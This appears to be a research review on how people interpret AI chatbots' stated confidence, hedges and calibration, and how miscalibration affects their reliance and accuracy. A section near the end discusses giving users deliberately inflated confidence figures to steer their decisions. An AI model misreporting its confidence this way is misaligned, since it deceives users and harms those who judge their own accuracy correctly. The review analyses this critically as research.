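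The human-like language made the chatbot seem more human, raising the average rating from 2.86 to 3.09 (p = 0.002), but trust averaged about 4.8 with both styles. The change in human-likeness was small, so this is only modest evidence that seeming human does not raise trust. When the chatbot used human-like language, people who received reliability information remembered fewer details from the video, a possible drawback of providing it.

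### Why perceived intelligence and trust go together

In an unplanned analysis, Kellij and Kerstholt also tested which ratings best predicted trust. Perceived intelligence was by far the strongest predictor. People who rated the agent's intelligence one standard deviation higher rated their trust 0.56 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for their other impressions of the agent, age, familiarity with AI and general willingness to trust AI. Animacy predicted trust weakly, and human-likeness did not predict it significantly.

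This correlation does not show that seeming intelligent makes a chatbot more trusted. People may have rated the chatbot as intelligent because they trusted it, or rated it highly on everything because they liked its answers. The two questionnaires also overlap, because the trust questionnaire includes beliefs about competence. To show that perceived intelligence affects trust, researchers would need to change how intelligent the chatbot seems without giving people another reason to trust it.

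Watching a video also leaves out much of what normally affects trust. Participants did not ask the chatbot questions or experience the results of a decision. They never learned whether the information in light blue was wrong more often than the information in dark blue, so they could not judge the disclosure. Their choice of action did not measure reliance either, because the chatbot described the fire without recommending what to do.

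### Seeming human and being trusted

Other experiments have changed a chatbot's manner more strongly. For Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, 58 people talked to a chatbot whose instructions gave it low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence. The effects of going from the lowest level to the highest, on seven-point scales, were:

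| | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| More warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| More competence | No significant effect | +2.3 |

Most of what made people trust the chatbot did not make it seem more human. Conversely, participants rated the chatbot as more human when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history, but they did not trust it more. In a separate group of 57 people, a chatbot that seemed to share their feelings came across as more human but no more trustworthy.

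The competence result may partly reflect how confident the chatbot sounded, because its instructions described competence as including confidence, along with intelligence, efficiency and skill. The less competent versions may have given worse answers, sounded less sure, or both, and the ratings don't show which.

People also distinguish between the capacity to think and the capacity to feel. In Stone (2025), *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, 529 people rated ChatGPT as more capable of thinking than infants and animals, but less capable of experience. If disclosure makes an agent seem to have a mind, the effect of disclosure on trust may depend on which of these capacities people infer.

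In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them advice labelled as ChatGPT's, and let them change their answers. Participants also rated ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100, giving an average of 59 for thinking abilities such as reasoning and memory and 12 for feelings such as fear and happiness. Participants who gave higher ratings for thinking took its advice more often, while those who gave higher ratings for feeling took it slightly less often.

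People who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but they did not follow its advice more often (r = −0.10). A study that measured only stated trust would have supported the idea that people trust an AI more when they think it has a mind. The link between perceived intelligence and advice-taking is also only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how intelligent ChatGPT seemed.

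The way an AI is presented can also change which mental capacities people think it has. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found this effect when language models were described as companions, but Stone found no such effect when he varied whether a news story described them in human or computational terms.

### Confidence that people assume

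People may think an AI is confident even if it states no confidence. For *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming ran seven experiments with about 500 participants in total. Participants watched human and AI agents make choices and judged how confident each agent was. They attributed more confidence to the AI even when the two behaved identically. The difference was smaller when the task was to recognise emotions, and in a further experiment Colombatto and Fleming traced it to people's existing beliefs about what each agent could do.

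When an experiment compares an agent that discloses its confidence with one that does not, people who see no stated confidence still have an impression of how confident the agent is, and that impression may be high. Disclosing a confidence of 70% could then make the agent seem less capable. This might help explain the lower intelligence ratings in Kellij and Kerstholt's experiment, although their participants' estimates of reliability hardly differed.

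### Ratings of an agent whose confidence is wrong

No published experiment appears to have varied an agent's calibration and measured how human-like or intelligent people thought it was. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which accuracy varied. In the population task, Colombatto and colleagues drew the advice from the answers of ten earlier participants, so its quality varied. Perceived intelligence was unrelated to the quality of the advice, even among people who gave their ratings afterwards. Participants had little chance to notice how good the advice was, because the task gave feedback only on attention checks. In the experiment by Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, people could watch the robot make mistakes, and they rated an unreliable robot as less intelligent.

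Misstated confidence is harder to notice than a wrong answer. A chatbot that added "I might be wrong" to answers at random would at first sound just as reflective as one that added it to its weakest answers. If agents seem intelligent because they sound reflective, users should initially rate both chatbots as equally intelligent, even though only the second chatbot's warnings would be useful.

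## How people turn an AI's stated confidence into belief

Someone with no record of a chatbot's earlier answers must judge a new one from its content and from how sure the chatbot sounds. People have the same problem with human advisers, and they often solve it by assuming that a confident adviser is a knowledgeable one. Psychologists call this shortcut the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone proposed it in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), after asking people to compare hypothetical financial advisers who had judged how likely various shares were to rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, even though that adviser was overconfident. (A later section covers what happens when people find out that an adviser was overconfident.)

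*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) cites research that links confidence to credibility in other settings, such as children judging adults and jurors judging expert witnesses. Treating confidence as a sign of credibility is reasonable as long as people who know more also sound surer. That link can easily break with a language model, because anyone who writes its instructions can make it sound certain or doubtful without changing what it knows.

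### How much of a model's confidence reaches its readers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares how well a model's internal confidence and the judgement of people who had read only the model's words predict whether its answer is right.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. The researchers used these probabilities to measure its internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability the model gave to the letter of its answer, relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true". Users normally see neither figure, so internal confidence is not the same as stated confidence. Participants read the question and the model's explanation,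 then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

The calibration gap is the difference between the calibration error of readers' estimates and that of the model's internal confidence. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 50% in each of ten answers and gets five right, while a reader gives each answer a 90% chance of being right. The model's expected calibration error is zero and the reader's is 0.40, so the gap is 0.40. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well readers' estimates and the model's internal confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by the AUC.

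The study had 301 American participants, who each judged 40 answers. The researchers chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in each model's usual style. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
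|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers scored only slightly above 0.50, the score expected from guessing. Their estimates were also much less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. The models were also overconfident on those questions, but less so.

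In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal confidence. Each question appeared about equally often with each wording across the 179 participants. This separated the effect of the stated confidence from the effect of whether it was justified. Participants' estimates rose with each increase in stated confidence for all three models, and the statistical evidence for each rise was very strong.

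Longer explanations also raised people's estimates. Estimates were highest for long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), lower for short ones (24 to 34 words), and lowest for bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. People seem to have treated length as another sign of knowledge.

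Steyvers and colleagues then tested whether wording that matched the model's internal confidence would help. They kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match, such as "not sure" when internal confidence was low, and the calibration gap and discrimination gap narrowed. This was a simulation, since no participant used a model whose wording always matched. People who used one for long enough to notice might give its wording more weight.

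Better estimates did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who can't answer a question alone may learn that the model is probably wrong but still not know the right answer.

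Even perfect wording cannot give readers more information than the model's internal confidence contains. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions, across several models and ways of measuring confidence. In one example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

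### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Steyvers and colleagues worded all of the AI's expressions of doubt in the first person. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether this wording matters. In their preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. Some saw answers with first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but…". Others saw answers with impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but…", or with no hedge.

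First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. They also made people's own answers more accurate, apparently because people followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This difference in significance does not prove that the two wordings differ in effect, so the evidence that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones is weaker than the evidence that they have an effect.

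Any difference in how people respond to the two phrases may arise because "I'm not sure" means that the system may have got the answer wrong, while "It's not clear" could also mean that doctors disagree, in which case the answer might be the best one available. The first-person phrase may also make a system seem more like a person who knows their limits, but people trusted the more human-like system less.

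Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by each of a long list of phrases:

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

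People relied on "I would answer it's" as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's", even though the first phrase expresses no particular level of confidence. This fits the earlier finding that people assume an AI is confident when it states no confidence level. The percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if about 25 people had judged each phrase, so a gap of a few points between two phrases means little.

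A much larger experiment later found a much smaller effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble, or a sentence in the answer with icons for its sources. The others saw only source icons or nothing extra.

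People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They rated right answers higher than wrong ones by about the same margin. The researchers found no sign that the effect of stated confidence depended on whether the answer was right, so high confidence seems to have made wrong answers more believable too. People who saw a confidence indicator often rated accuracy and trust no differently from people who saw none.

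The effect may have been small because each person saw only one answer. A "low confidence" label stands out more after several "high confidence" ones, and participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues saw all three levels many times. The placement of the stated confidence is a less likely explanation, because Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between expressing confidence in the answer and showing it beneath.

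### Words and percentages as scales

A phrase such as "very likely" can inform people only if the probability they attach to it roughly matches the AI's accuracy when it uses the phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* by giving each phrase two values. The first was the probability that people attach to the phrase, taken from earlier psychological research on 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The second reflected how accurate a model's answers were when it used the phrase.

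To find the second value, the researchers asked models to answer questions using phrases from the list. They then calculated the set of values that best predicted which answers were right. They therefore inferred GPT-4o's value for "very likely" from which of its answers to science questions were right, rather than by asking it for a number.

| Phrase | Average human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
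|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The two values nearly match for "sure" but are far apart for "very likely". People take "very likely" as a stronger claim than "I think", but GPT-4o's results suggest that its "I think" answers deserved more belief.

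The fitted values are more useful as a rough ranking than as success rates. GPT-4o probably wasn't wrong every time it wrote "likely", as the fitted value for that word would imply. The values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and several phrases share the same value, which suggests that some are based on few examples or that the researchers rescaled the results. The human readings also combine studies that used different methods, which may be why "almost certain" scores as high as "absolutely certain".

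A separate test gives firmer evidence of a mismatch. The researchers scored GPT-4o's confidence phrases using the values people assign to them, and on a set of school mathematics problems the AUC was 0.41, worse than guessing. The model's right answers tended to come with phrases that people read as less confident than those attached to its wrong answers. Values fitted to the model raised the AUC to about 0.60. But the human values did clearly better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, so people's ordinary readings of these phrases usually carry some information about whether an answer is right.

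A percentage makes clear how much confidence the AI is stating, but people may still disagree about what it measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young chatbot users before their experiment. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

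Eight interviews can show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. If some users read "85% confident" as "already checked", even a perfectly calibrated figure could lead them to check too little. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment, people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw labels.

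Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources.

### Marking doubt inside an answer

A single phrase or percentage covers a whole answer, but an answer may contain several claims, some more doubtful than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of showing which parts of an answer are uncertain. They divided 192 people into four groups of 48. Everyone read the same language model answers to eight medical questions, four right and four wrong, and then answered the questions themselves. They could click on links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

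One group saw no uncertainty. A second saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the answer with a red background behind uncertain words, darker for greater uncertainty.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the AI | Gave the right answer | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
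|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Claims and arguments | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, from 83% to 89% of the time when it was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Because agreement rose by a similar amount in both cases, the marks did not help people choose which answers to accept, and people's accuracy did not improve.

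People may have agreed more because of how the researchers calculated word-level uncertainty. They used the probability the model gave each word as it wrote the answer. In fluent text, many words are easy to predict whether or not the claim is true, so an answer with only a few red words might look mostly reliable even if its central claim is wrong.

The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but people who saw it checked other sources less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. One participant in that group did not check because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

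Checking less can be harmless when the AI's answers are right. People who saw the diagram searched the web for 34% of the AI's wrong answers but only 16% of its right ones, so some of the searches they skipped may have been unnecessary. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind in the group that saw no uncertainty. But the diagram did not make people more accurate, so their better-aimed searches brought no clear benefit.

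The experiment compared three complete designs, so it can't show that the level of detail alone caused these differences. The displays also differed in appearance and in how they got their figures. The bar and the diagram used the model's self-reported percentages, while the coloured words used the probabilities it had given to each word. The researchers checked that the displays did not obviously contradict one another, and argue that in practice each level of detail needs its own method.

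The parts of an answer that people doubt vary in size. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people read long answers from a language model and highlighted whatever seemed uncertain. They marked single words, whole sentences, longer passages and connections between statements. Very specific details often made them suspicious, as did many details packed together. This is almost the opposite of the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found, perhaps because Mei and colleagues asked people to look for problems.

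### The confidence people already have

People who read an AI's stated confidence often have their own confidence to compare it with. Suppose a woman is 90% sure of one prediction and an AI is 80% sure of the opposite. If she compares the two figures, she will keep her own prediction. But if she is right only 60% of the time when she feels 90% sure, she should usually switch. Her overconfidence can lead her to reject the AI's prediction even when the AI's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated.

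Ma and colleagues studied this comparison in three experiments in which people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. In the first experiment, 94 people each made 20 predictions, stated their confidence in each one, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final choice. The AI was well calibrated. Its confidence averaged 60% on ten predictions, of which six were right, and 90% on the other ten, of which nine were right.

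About half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, and the rest saw only its predictions. Those who saw the confidence followed fewer wrong predictions but also rejected more right ones, so they were no more accurate. Showing accurate confidence seems to have made people more cautious in general.

People whose own confidence was poorly calibrated had higher rates of both over-reliance (a correlation of 0.34) and under-reliance (0.40). Skill at the task may explain part of this link, because the researchers used the simple scoring method, which counts over-reliance even when the advice changed nothing. People who are bad at the task would score worse on that measure whatever they thought of the AI.

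The second experiment had no AI and tested three ways to improve the calibration of people's own confidence. Some participants thought of reasons they might be wrong, some bet on their predictions, and some did a practice session with feedback on whether they had been right and whether they tended to be overconfident. Thinking of reasons and getting feedback improved calibration, but betting did not. People who received no help had the worst calibration, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups rated theirs. Without feedback, people may have little idea that their confidence needs correcting.

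In the third experiment, 57 people received the feedback training before working with the AI, and 60 did not. Both groups saw the AI's confidence. Overall, the trained group agreed with the AI about as often as the untrained group, but when they disagreed with it, they more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They rejected fewer of its correct predictions and performed better, though they followed its wrong ones about as often.

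Comparing people's own confidence with an AI's works best if the two come from separate judgements, but the AI can change how confident people feel. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the bar and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers, although none of the displays significantly changed their confidence in the AI's answers. An overconfident AI could instead make its users overconfident, so that their own doubts no longer protect them from its mistakes.

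In an experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and this shift could last after they stopped working with the AI. The shift was weaker when people learned immediately whether each decision was right.

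## What wrong confidence does to people's decisions

Someone who takes an AI's stated confidence at face value can choose between its answer and her own by following the AI whenever that confidence is higher than her own chance of being right. This rule gives the best result when the stated confidence is accurate, and often when it isn't. If an AI is right 85% of the time but claims 95%, a person who is right 75% of the time should still follow it. Miscalibration harms the decision only when the person's own accuracy falls between the AI's true accuracy and its stated confidence.

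### How much a wrong figure costs

Suppose a user can answer 75 of 100 questions correctly on her own. The table shows how she would do with five AIs if she followed the rule.

| AI's right answers | AI's stated confidence | What she does | Her right answers | Cost of the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% | Keeps her own answers | 75 | 0 |
| 70 | 80% | Follows the AI | 70 | 5 |
| 70 | 99% | Follows the AI | 70 | 5 |
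| 80 | 80% | Follows the AI | 80 | 0 |
| 80 | 70% | Keeps her own answers | 75 | 5 |

Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and uses an AI's answers whenever it claims to be more accurate than she is. If the AI is right 70% of the time but claims 80%, she uses its answers and her accuracy falls by five points. If it is right 80% of the time but claims 70%, she keeps her own answers and misses a five-point gain. An AI that is right 70% of the time does her no more harm by claiming 99% than by claiming 80%, since she follows it either way. When a misstatement changes whose answers she uses, her loss is the difference between her accuracy and the AI's, however large the misstatement.

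But a larger misstatement harms more people. Suppose users' own accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. An AI that is right 70% of the time but claims 80% misleads the fifth of users whose accuracy lies between those figures. They lose five points of accuracy on average, so the average loss across all users is one point. If the AI claims 90%, it misleads two fifths of users, who lose ten points on average, so doubling the overstatement quadruples the average loss across all users to four points.

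The whole loss comes from questions where the person and the AI disagree. If each question has two possible answers and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the user's, the user who is right 75% of the time and the AI that is right 70% of the time will disagree on 400 of 1,000 questions. She is right on 225 of those and the AI is right on 175. If she always follows the AI, she gets 50 fewer questions right, a drop of five percentage points over all the questions but 12.5 over the disputed ones. An experiment with few disagreements could easily miss the effect.

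The rule assumes that every mistake is equally bad, that the user knows her own accuracy, which people often misjudge, and that she switches completely from one policy to the other. People may instead follow an AI somewhat more often as its stated confidence rises. Suppose they follow it on 70% of questions when it claims 70% confidence and on 80% when it claims 80%. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the higher claim lowers the score of a user who is right 75% of the time from 71.5 to 71 correct answers per 100 questions, but raises the score of a user who is right 60% of the time from 67 to 68. Overconfidence can therefore help people who are less accurate than the AI, as long as they would otherwise follow it too little.

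### The same accuracy at three levels of confidence

Li and colleagues measured these harms in an experiment with 126 people, who looked at photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco and tried to name the city. For each photograph, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, shown as a percentage and as a pointer on a coloured bar, and then made a final choice. They practised on ten photographs before judging 30 more, and were never told which answers were right. People got 65.1% of the photographs right without help.

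The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, and only its stated confidence differed. The results below come from the 2024 version of the paper, which the researchers later revised and retitled.

| AI's average stated confidence | Switched to the AI's answer | Switched to it when it was wrong | Did not switch to it when it was right | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
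| 70% | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

People followed the AI more when it stated higher confidence, even though its answers were no better. Overconfidence increased over-reliance, and underconfidence increased under-reliance. Both reduced the benefit of having the AI by about five points, and both reductions were statistically significant. People in every group still did better after seeing the AI's advice than before. The experiment had no group that saw the advice without a stated confidence, so it can't show whether wrong confidence is worse than none.

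The 83% and 73% probably include photographs that people had already got right, so they may not mean that people rejected most of the AI's right answers. The numbers are consistent if the "switched" column covers only disagreements, while the next two columns cover all the AI's wrong answers and all its right ones. By contrast, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses only disagreements for both measures.

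On this reading, the percentages give the following numbers of switches per person over the 30 photographs, of which the AI got 21 right and nine wrong.

| AI's average stated confidence | Switches to right answers | Switches to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 3.7 |

When the AI was overconfident, each person adopted about one more wrong answer and no more right ones. Underconfidence led each person to miss about two right answers without avoiding any wrong ones. The lack of an offsetting benefit may be surprising, since people who follow an AI more should also adopt more of its right answers, and people who follow it less should avoid more of its wrong ones.

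People may have had few right answers left to gain by switching to the AI's answer. If their first answers were right about 65% of the time, they would have been wrong on about seven of the 21 photographs that the AI got right, and the group that saw 70% confidence switched on nearly six of those. It is harder to explain why lower confidence did not protect people from wrong answers. Each score could vary by up to 15 points around the group's average, and the design did not hold constant how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, so this might have differed between the groups along with the average.

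The harm from overconfidence is consistent with the decision rule because people's chance of being right varied from photograph to photograph. A skyline with a famous tower is easier to place than a side street. On average, people were right 65% of the time, below both the AI's true figure of 70% and its inflated figure of 80%, so going by the averages alone, they should have followed the AI in either case. But if the group that saw 70% confidence started near 65%, it finished near 77%, well above the AI's own accuracy. Its members must have been choosing well between their own answers and the AI's, and an inflated figure could persuade them to give up answers they had good reason to keep.

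Li and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which divides a difference between groups into parts associated with other measurements. Overconfidence lowered accuracy by 4.7 points overall. They attributed a loss of 6.2 points to people following wrong advice and a gain of 2.9 points to people following the AI more in general. The small remainder could be due to chance. The analysis adds little evidence about causes, because switching from a right answer to wrong advice lowers accuracy by definition.

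### Reliance changed but trust did not

After the practice photographs, participants judged whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one chose correctly. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence matched its accuracy.

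Their trust ratings hardly differed either. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the AI's answers averaged 5.0 in the group that saw 60% confidence and 5.2 in the other two (p = 0.33). Average trust in the confidence scores ranged from 4.9 to 5.1, and in the AI's overall ability from 4.9 to 5.2. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point. But people switched to the AI's answer almost 30 percentage points more often at 80% confidence than at 60%, a difference that a study relying only on the questionnaire would have missed.

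This pattern makes sense if people took each figure as information about a particular photograph. They could consider two AIs equally honest and competent and still be more likely to follow the one that stated 80% confidence than the one that stated 60%. Without feedback, they could not know that the figures were wrong. In a second experiment, described in the next section, Li and colleagues told people about the miscalibration.

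Some experiments don't keep accuracy constant. In *Adjust for Trust*, the calibrated AI was right 71% of the time and the overconfident one 64%, so a difference in how people used them could come from the overconfident AI's extra mistakes.

### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

An AI can also have the right average confidence but attach high confidence to the wrong answers. Fregosi and colleagues studied how such mismatches affected 184 people solving 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 20, and each of its answers came with a sentence describing it as highly, moderately or slightly confident. Participants answered each puzzle, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer.

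The researchers judged calibration answer by answer, and counted the AI as miscalibrated when it was highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. It was calibrated on eight puzzles, miscalibrated on seven, and moderately confident on the other five. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by only two points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

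Fregosi and colleagues also calculated two ratios to measure bias. Automation bias applies to people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice. It is how often they ended up wrong divided by how often they stayed right. Conservatism bias applies to people who started with a wrong answer and then saw right advice. It is how often they stayed wrong divided by how often they corrected their answer. A ratio above 1 means that the harmful response was more common than the helpful one.

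| Advice | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Miscalibrated | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Moderate confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

People with a right answer usually kept it, even when the AI was highly confident in a wrong one. But people with a wrong answer usually failed to correct it when the AI was right and only slightly confident. The AI's underconfidence therefore seems to have done more damage than its overconfidence on these puzzles. One reason is that the puzzles were so hard that few people had a right answer to lose and many had a wrong one that good advice could have corrected.

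The bias measures don't provide separate evidence about calibration. Only wrong advice can produce automation bias, and the researchers called wrong advice miscalibrated whenever its confidence was high. Automation bias is therefore exactly the same for miscalibrated advice as for high-confidence advice, and for calibrated advice as for low-confidence advice. Conservatism bias shows almost the same overlap. The measures therefore show that people followed high-confidence advice more and low-confidence advice less, which is enough to produce the harm.

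A participant with no ability to judge the AI would show the same pattern. Suppose she adopts every highly confident answer, ignores every slightly confident one, and has a 26% chance of solving any puzzle alone. Highly confident advice raises her chance of a right answer by 74 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 26 when it is wrong. Slightly confident advice has no effect. She would gain on the calibrated puzzles and lose on the miscalibrated ones, even though she couldn't tell them apart.

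Fregosi and colleagues judged calibration one answer at a time, so they would count even a perfectly calibrated AI's confident errors as miscalibrated. Their two sets of puzzles are better understood as showing what happens when an AI has high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, and what happens when this is reversed. Of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, eight fit the first pattern and seven fit the reverse, so participants were working with one AI whose confidence barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

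The puzzles may account for some of the difference. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and stated confidence. If the AI was right more often on the calibrated puzzles, or if its right answers were easier to recognise there, people would have gained more on those puzzles whatever confidence it stated. The researchers recommend that future studies randomise the order. Randomly assigning confidence levels to puzzles would solve the larger problem, which is that each puzzle always appeared with the same confidence level.

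Participants also rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4. Calibrated advice averaged 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09, a small but significant difference. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when confidence and correctness did not match. But people rated highly confident advice at 2.48 and slightly confident advice at 1.87, so a somewhat larger share of highly confident advice among the calibrated puzzles would be enough to produce the difference, even if nobody sensed a mismatch.

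### Can exaggerated confidence improve decisions?

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that if people respond imperfectly to accurate confidence figures, inaccurate ones might lead them to better decisions. They trained a model on thousands of earlier interactions to predict how people would use a piece of advice, given its stated confidence. They then used the model to find the stated confidence that would lead to the best final judgements, and showed people these adjusted figures instead of the accurate ones.

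The adjusted figures made the AI look more confident than it was. In tests on four tasks with images, text and tables, people's final judgements improved, as measured by how accurate the judgements were and how confident people were in them. Greater confidence helps only when a judgement is right, so the gain in accuracy matters more.

*Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, explains that people tended to ignore advice that sounded unsure, which is a mistake when they overestimate their own accuracy.

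An AI's exaggerated confidence could help a user who follows whichever of them is more confident. Suppose she is right 75% of the time but feels 85% sure, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI reports 80% confidence, she keeps her own answers and gets 75 out of 100 right. If it reports 90%, she follows it and gets 80 right, because its exaggeration offsets her overconfidence.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found this kind of overconfidence in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information and to a lesser extent because they underestimated the AI. An accurate statement of the AI's confidence can't fully correct this error, because the error is mostly in how people judge their own information.

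Li and colleagues found that people made worse decisions when an AI overstated its confidence. This finding and that of Vodrahalli and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Exaggeration helps when people neglect good advice, but the people who saw accurate confidence in the city experiment seem to have adopted most of the right answers that could help them. Li and colleagues also raised the AI's average confidence by a fixed ten points, while Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their adjustment to fit how people had responded in the past.

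An adjustment to an AI's stated confidence that helps one user can harm another. Suppose a second user is also right 75% of the time but judges her own accuracy correctly. She will follow an AI that is right 80% of the time without any exaggeration. If a different AI is right 70% of the time but claims 80%, she will follow it too, and her accuracy will fall from 75% to 70%. The overconfident user, who feels 85% sure, will ignore that AI and lose nothing. A developer who chooses one adjustment for everyone has to weigh the first user's gain against the second user's loss.

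### Calibration that takes the user's confidence into account

Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez found in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that even a perfectly rational person may be unable to make good use of confidence that is calibrated in the ordinary sense, if it combines badly with what she already knows.

Suppose a bank clerk wants to hold a payment only if it is more likely than not to be fraudulent. An AI gives each of 200 payments either a 40% or a 20% chance of fraud, and the clerk herself finds some of them suspicious.

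| AI's figure | Clerk's impression | Payments | Fraudulent payments | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Suspicious | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 40% | Not suspicious | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 20% | Suspicious | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| 20% | Not suspicious | 75 | 5 | 7% |

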